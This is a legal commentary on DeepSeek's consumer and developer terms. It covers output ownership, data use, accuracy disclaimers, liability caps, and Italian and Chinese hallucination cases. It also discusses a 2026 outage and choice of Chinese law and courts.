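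In January 2025, Ropes & Gray read the unfair-competition clause more broadly, suggesting that it could prohibit benchmarking (testing models against each other) if a court considered that anticompetitive. The terms still contain the wording the firm quoted, but clause 4.2 allows academic research, so an ordinary published comparison is probably safe.

The company can therefore train and sell its model, with some limits. It can't use DeepSeek's name for the product without permission (clause 5.2 of the Open Platform Terms). If it publishes the training data, it must label the answers as AI-generated. The labelling rule covers outputs "generated by the Services", so it apparently doesn't cover text that the new model generates later.

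The company could also avoid the service contracts by downloading a DeepSeek model and generating the training data on its own computers. Alibaba Cloud's *开源模型协议条款说明*, a list of open-source model licences, lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash models under the MIT License. In its R1 announcement, DeepSeek said this licence places no restrictions on commercial use.

### The contrast with OpenAI and Anthropic

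OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, also assigns users its rights, "if any", in outputs. Winston & Strawn therefore thought that OpenAI might struggle to bring a copyright claim against DeepSeek over distillation.

OpenAI has relied on its contract instead. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *AI Copying AI*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of breaking its terms of use by harvesting large amounts of data from its products to train models such as R1. Both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their services to build competing models. A customer can therefore hold whatever copyright exists in an output and still have agreed not to use it to train a competing model.

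DeepSeek no longer asks for that promise, but its permission covers only its own outputs. If the company in the example added ChatGPT answers to its training data, it would still have to comply with OpenAI's terms for those answers.

### DeepSeek's own use of conversations

Users have rights in their inputs and outputs, but clause 4.3 of the March 2026 Terms of Use also lets DeepSeek use them "to a minimal extent" to run, develop or improve its services and the technology behind them. DeepSeek must first securely encrypt the data and remove identifying details so that nobody can trace it back to a specific person. The DSeek edition has the same clause.

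This condition protects people's identities better than it protects secrets. If an engineer pastes in an unreleased product design, DeepSeek could delete the engineer's name and still have the design. The clause has no exception for confidential business information, and "minimal extent" is undefined.

Users can opt out by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". In its February 2025 privacy policy, DeepSeek instead told people who refused such processing to write to an email address. Ropes & Gray warned in January 2025 that DeepSeek might train on confidential material, which could then become public, and did not mention an opt-out. The purposes that the firm quoted from clause 4.3 have not changed, but its warning now applies mainly to users who leave the setting on.

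The clause does not specify what happens to conversations DeepSeek used before a person opted out. Feedback may also fall outside the opt-out, because section 7 lets DeepSeek use it "without restriction or compensation". Clause 1.2 describes liking or disliking an answer as feedback, but neither provision specifies whether feedback includes the conversation itself.

### Does clause 4.3 cover API data?

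Since January 2025, the developer contract has had no clause on DeepSeek's own use of inputs and outputs. In clause 5.4 of the May 2024 version, DeepSeek allowed itself the same de-identified use and promised not to use the data for unrelated purposes without separate consent.

The wording of the Terms of Use suggests that clause 4.3 now fills the gap. Clause 1.1 includes APIs in "the Services", and clause 4.3 applies to inputs and outputs without excluding those of developers. The precedence rule doesn't help developers, because a contract with no clause on a subject doesn't conflict with one that covers it. DeepSeek may have removed clause 5.4 because it considered the Terms of Use sufficient, as it did with many of the conduct rules.

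There are reasons to doubt this. In Section 4 of the January 2025 developer terms, DeepSeek repeats the general contract's rules on responsibility for inputs and rights in outputs but omits, perhaps deliberately, the rule on its own use. In clause 3.3, it also describes developers as delegating the processing of personal information to it, which suggests that it does this work on their behalf and not for its own purposes. It is also unclear whether the opt-out covers the API. *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, a blog post by the developer cncsmonster, found no opt-out setting for the API. The chatbot and the API share an account, but DeepSeek does not state in either contract that the chatbot's setting also controls API data.

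The wording alone somewhat favors applying clause 4.3, but it doesn't establish that DeepSeek trains on API data. A blog post by cncsmonster calls the position unclear and advises developers to assume that DeepSeek does. The post says OpenAI and Anthropic have explicitly committed not to train on API data. A blog post is weak evidence of DeepSeek's practice, but the advice is sensible. A developer can't rely on DeepSeek's published terms to promise customers that nobody will train on their messages. To make that promise, the developer would need a written commitment from DeepSeek or a model running on the developer's own servers.

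## Accuracy disclaimers, liability and the choice of Chinese law and courts

DeepSeek assigns its rights in outputs to users but takes almost no responsibility for whether the outputs are correct. In clause 5.1 of the March 2026 Terms of Use, DeepSeek warns users that outputs may contain errors and are "for your reference only". It tells them not to treat outputs as professional advice and to consult a professional on medical, legal or financial questions. In clause 5.2, it adds that web search may improve accuracy but can't eliminate mistakes.

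Much of this dates from the alpha test, when DeepSeek described answers as "for reference only" and not "any advice or commitment". But the alpha-test agreement did not contain the statement in clause 5.1 that outputs are not DeepSeek's "legal declaration of intent". In Chinese civil law, a declaration of intent is a statement intended to have legal effect, such as an offer to sell a car. DeepSeek's position is therefore that if the chatbot promises a user a refund, the company has not made that promise.

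Clause 5.1 also says that outputs "shall not form the basis for your further actions or omissions". DeepSeek probably meant only what the next sentence says, that users are solely responsible for what they do with an answer. Read literally, the wording would bar users from cooking from a recipe the chatbot wrote, and it is hard to reconcile with clause 4.2, which lets users build products from outputs.

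Clause 5.4 has more practical effect. It requires a person to review outputs used for important decisions about housing, credit, education, employment, insurance, law or medicine. A landlord who asks DeepSeek to rank rental applicants must therefore have someone review the ranking, and the landlord alone is liable for the decision. DeepSeek doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a clerk who only glances at each ranking before approving it might satisfy the wording.

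The April 2026 developer terms repeat most of the accuracy warnings (clause 8.1) but not the rule on human review. That rule should still apply to developers through the general contract.

### The Italian case on hallucination warnings

On April 2, 2025, Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, opened a case against DeepSeek over "hallucinations", meaning answers that contain false or invented information. According to AGCM (2025), the chatbot's warning was "Generated by AI, for reference only", and it appeared in English even when a user wrote in Italian. DeepSeek replied that the warning was sufficient and that no AI provider had found a way to eliminate hallucinations.

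The authority accepted DeepSeek's commitments on December 16, 2025, and closed the case without finding an infringement. In DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the company undertook to:

- translate the Terms of Use into Italian and show that version to users with Italian internet addresses;
- place a permanent Italian warning under the chat box, telling users always to check answers;
- add a separate notice to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
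- train its staff in Italian consumer law and work on reducing hallucinations.

These commitments are binding. If DeepSeek fails to carry them out, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and repeated failures can lead to a suspension of business for up to 30 days. In April 2026, the AGCM reported in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* that the permanent warnings were in place.

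It is unclear whether the case led to the accuracy clauses. The timing suggests a link, since DeepSeek had 90 days from the decision to act, and the new Terms of Use are dated eleven days after that period ended on March 16, 2026. But DeepSeek had promised to translate its terms, not to rewrite them, and neither the decision nor the April announcement attributes the new clauses to the case. According to the decision, the existing English terms already had a part on hallucination risks, so at least some of that wording is older.

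Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, considers DeepSeek an intermediary service under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates what such services put in their terms, and it reserved the right to take action of its own. The AGCM disagreed with that classification, partly because DeepSeek searches the web only when a user turns that function on.

### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court has considered whether a chatbot's promise binds the company behind it. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), published in 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in DeepSeek's home province of Zhejiang, gives the fullest account. On June 29, 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus that did not exist, repeated the claim when Liang objected, and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After Liang supplied the university's own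 admissions information, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, where Liang then sued for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. It held that an AI is not a legal person and can't make a declaration of intent, either for itself or as the company's agent. The company had not used the model to communicate its own promises or shown any willingness to be bound by the model's answers. Liang also had no good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer.

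The court then asked whether the company was at fault for the false information. It treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. A provider must strictly screen out content the law prohibits, warn users prominently about inaccuracy, and use the industry's usual methods to make answers more reliable. The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up sources before answering. Liang also had no evidence of a missed application or other loss.

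The ruling partly helps DeepSeek. Clause 5.1 matches the court's view of promises made by an AI, and warnings in a user agreement count in the provider's favor, though they were only part of the evidence of reasonable care. The court also expected direct, immediate warnings when a user has a lot at stake, so a provider that relied only on a sentence deep in its terms might well lose.

浙江法治报 does not name the company, and the trial's location in Hangzhou doesn't establish that it was DeepSeek, since other AI companies are based there too. The law firm Gowling WLG dates the dismissal to January 2026, two months before DeepSeek's new terms, but there is no evidence that one led to the other.

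The case offers little reassurance to developers who use DeepSeek's models for customer service. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German appeal court in Hamm that held a medical practice liable for misleading commercial statements by the chatbot on its website. The court rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party. A developer in the same position could not easily pass the cost to DeepSeek, because clause 8.1 of the April 2026 developer terms makes developers and their end users responsible for decisions based on outputs.

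### What DeepSeek would have to pay

DeepSeek provides its services "as is" and "as available". Under clause 8.3 of the Terms of Use, it does not promise that they will run without interruption or that outputs will be accurate, secure or free of other people's rights. In the alpha test, DeepSeek accepted no liability for damage from using the service (clause 7.1), but it now accepts some liability, up to a cap.

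| | Terms of Use, March 2026 | Open Platform Terms, DSeek edition, April 2026 | Open Platform Terms, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that DeepSeek pays | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater (8.4) | Fees consumed in the past twelve months (7.3) | Fees consumed in the past twelve months (7.2) |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded, except for intent or gross negligence (8.4) | Excluded without exception (7.3) | Excluded without exception (7.2) |
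| Losses where DeepSeek is also at fault | Shared according to fault (8.2) | No sharing rule; developer "solely responsible" (7.2) | No sharing rule; developer "solely responsible" (7.1) |
| User's indemnity for third-party claims | Yes (8.5) | Yes (7.7) | Yes (7.4) |

Suppose a user of the free app relies on a wrong answer about customs rules and loses a $400 parcel. The user would first have to establish that DeepSeek is liable despite its warnings. Even then, the cap would limit the payment to $100, and DeepSeek could still argue that it owes nothing because the parcel was an indirect loss.

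Suppose a developer spent $40 on the API over the past year, and a fault in the service costs them $300 in repairs and $2,000 in lost profits. The terms exclude the lost profits, and DeepSeek would pay at most $40 toward the repairs. The $100 minimum in the general terms doesn't apply, because the developer terms set a different cap and prevail. The developer's cap is therefore lower than that of the person who paid nothing. A larger prepaid balance wouldn't raise it, since only fees "actually consumed" count, and a developer who ran into a fault on the first day might be limited to a few cents.

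The caps protect only DeepSeek. Users also give DeepSeek an indemnity, agreeing to cover its losses from claims that third parties bring because the user broke the terms or the law. If the developer published a defamatory article written with the API and the person it defamed obtained $5,000 from DeepSeek, the developer could owe DeepSeek the full amount plus reasonable legal fees.

An app user in that position could invoke the shared-fault rule, for instance if DeepSeek's model had invented the allegation. DeepSeek might dispute that the rule applies because it is in clause 8.2 and not in the indemnity, although clause 8.2 also covers third-party claims. The argument is harder for developers, because the developer terms make them "solely responsible" for claims resulting from their violations.

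### The outage of October 15, 2026

DeepSeek's API was down from 8:11 a.m. to 1:04 p.m. Beijing time on October 15, 2026. The company compensated customers the same day. According to the notice reprinted in National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布补偿通知* (2026), it credited each account with the full amount spent from October 8 to 14, and future API charges would use up this credit first.

DeepSeek's developer terms of January 2025 and April 2026 both disclaim uninterrupted service, and neither version offers credits after an outage. Clause 7.5 of the April 2026 terms also excludes liability for interruptions, errors and apparently data leaks from causes beyond DeepSeek's reasonable control, such as power cuts and hacking. The alpha-test agreement had a similar list, but the January 2025 terms did not.

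Clause 7.5 might not have covered this outage anyway. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Offers Compensation After Nearly Five-Hour Outage* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed the cause but was removing "single-point dependencies", parts whose failure can bring down a whole system. Such dependencies sound like a weakness within the company's control. DeepSeek could still have relied on the "as is" clause and the cap.

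Crediting a week's spending for less than five hours of downtime is generous compared with the contract, but it may not cover the damage. If the developer in the example had spent the $40 evenly over the year, the credit would have been about 77 cents. Users on social media reported amounts from a few Chinese cents to more than 1,000 yuan ($149). Someone who had spent nothing that week would have received nothing, even if the outage ruined a product launch. Credit is also of little use to a customer who wants to leave. Yicai Global counted at least ten major outages in 2026, so developers have good reason to arrange a backup supplier.

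### Chinese law and the Hangzhou courts

Mainland Chinese law governs both contracts, and either side may sue in a court with jurisdiction over the Hangzhou company's registered office (clauses 10.1 and 10.2 of both 2026 texts). Apart from the company's name, these rules have hardly changed since the alpha test.

The main change is that app users can now sue without negotiating first. Under the alpha-test agreement, the parties had to negotiate and could sue if that failed. The March 2026 Terms of Use provide only that the parties "can" try to settle a dispute amicably, and that either party "also" has the right to sue. Developers must still negotiate first under both the January 2025 and April 2026 terms.

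DeepSeek does not describe the Hangzhou courts as the only ones available, so a user could argue that the phrase "has the right to file a lawsuit" leaves other courts open. But courts often presume that parties who name a court mean to exclude the rest, so it would be risky for a business to rely on this reading.

### Do the limits hold under Chinese law?

The choice of Chinese law can also work against DeepSeek, because China's Civil Code restricts standard terms, which one side drafts in advance for repeated use and does not negotiate. These protections cover businesses as well as consumers, so a software company in Canada can rely on them if Chinese law governs its contract.

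Article 496 requires the drafter to draw reasonable attention to terms that limit its liability. If it doesn't, the other side can argue that they never became part of the contract. DeepSeek put the liability cap in capital letters in the app's terms but not in the developers' terms, where it capitalized the "as is" clause directly below the cap. A developer could therefore argue that the cap isn't part of the contract, unless DeepSeek drew attention to it in some other way, such as during registration.

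Under Article 497, a standard term is void if it unreasonably reduces the drafter's liability or increases the other side's. A cap of $40 on a $40 service may be reasonable for an ordinary mistake. The uncapped indemnity is more open to challenge, especially where DeepSeek contributed to the loss. If a term has two plausible meanings, Article 498 requires the court to choose the one less favorable to the drafter. This would help an app user who relied on the shared-fault rule.

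The clearest limit is Article 506, under which a contract can't exclude liability for personal injury, or for property loss that a party causes intentionally or through gross negligence. The developer terms make no exception for either, but the $40 cap still shouldn't apply if DeepSeek knowingly left a serious flaw in its API and the flaw destroyed a customer's data. The app's cap shouldn't apply in such a case either, because its terms limit liability only as far as the law permits.

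### Consumers outside China

DeepSeek states in clause 8.1 of the Terms of Use that the terms do not affect statutory rights that consumers can't give up by contract. It does not list those rights, so users have to check their own law for them. The clause does not help companies, but an individual who uses the API for a hobby might still be a consumer, despite the label "developer".

Even a Hangzhou court might not apply Chinese law to a foreign consumer. Under Article 42 of China's 2010 statute on the choice of law, the law of the consumer's habitual residence normally governs a consumer contract. The law of the place where the business provides the service applies instead if the consumer chooses it or if the business has not carried on relevant activities where the consumer lives.

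DeepSeek could argue that it provides the chatbot from China and that a user in Lyon chose Chinese law by ticking a box. The user could answer that Article 42 gives the choice to the consumer, and that accepting a non-negotiable clause is hardly a choice. The user's argument fits the rule's purpose better, but it is unclear from the text whether accepting a standard clause is enough.

EU law protects the same user more clearly if DeepSeek directs its business to the user's country. Under the Rome I Regulation, a choice of foreign law can't remove the mandatory protections of the consumer's home law. Under the recast Brussels I Regulation, the consumer can sue at home, and a court clause agreed before the dispute can't take that right away. The UK has similar rules on home courts, and its Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes unfair terms non-binding on consumers. The Act's protections apply despite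 a choice of foreign law if the contract has a close connection with the UK.

Whether DeepSeek directs its business to a country depends on the facts. In the Italian case, DeepSeek pointed out that it had run no advertising campaigns there. But it has since undertaken to show Italian terms to Italian users, which the AGCM called the first national adaptation of the site anywhere. That gives Italian consumers a strong argument that DeepSeek directs its business to Italy. British users can point to the DSeek edition in the "en-UK" folder, although a folder name is weaker evidence than a translation made for a particular market.

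These protections may also cover free users. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* reports that the AGCM treats using a free chatbot as a commercial decision under Italian consumer law. EU rules on digital services can also apply when consumers provide personal data instead of money. Under those rules, a trader can offer less than the quality consumers may reasonably expect only if it points out the specific shortcoming and the consumer separately accepts it, so a general "as is" clause is unlikely to be enough. The UK's rules on the quality of digital content mainly cover paid content, so a free user there would probably have to challenge the clause as unfair.

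These consumer rules do not protect businesses. A London company that builds a product on the API should expect an English court to respect the choice of Chinese law and, in most cases, to leave the dispute to the courts in Hangzhou.

### Collecting on a judgment

A consumer who wins in a court at home may still struggle to collect. DeepSeek told the AGCM that it has no offices outside China, so there may be no local assets for a court to seize. The consumer would then have to ask a Chinese court to recognize the judgment, under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. The Hangzhou clause could be an obstacle here too, because Chinese courts can refuse to recognize a foreign judgment if the parties had agreed that only another court could hear the case.

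Suing in Hangzhou avoids that problem, but few people would hire a Chinese lawyer to recover $100. Complaining to a regulator costs less and may achieve more. DeepSeek acknowledged in its filing that the AGCM got no response when it first tried to notify the company, and published the notice in its bulletin instead. Three months later, DeepSeek was offering to translate its contract, though the settlement included no compensation for Italian users.
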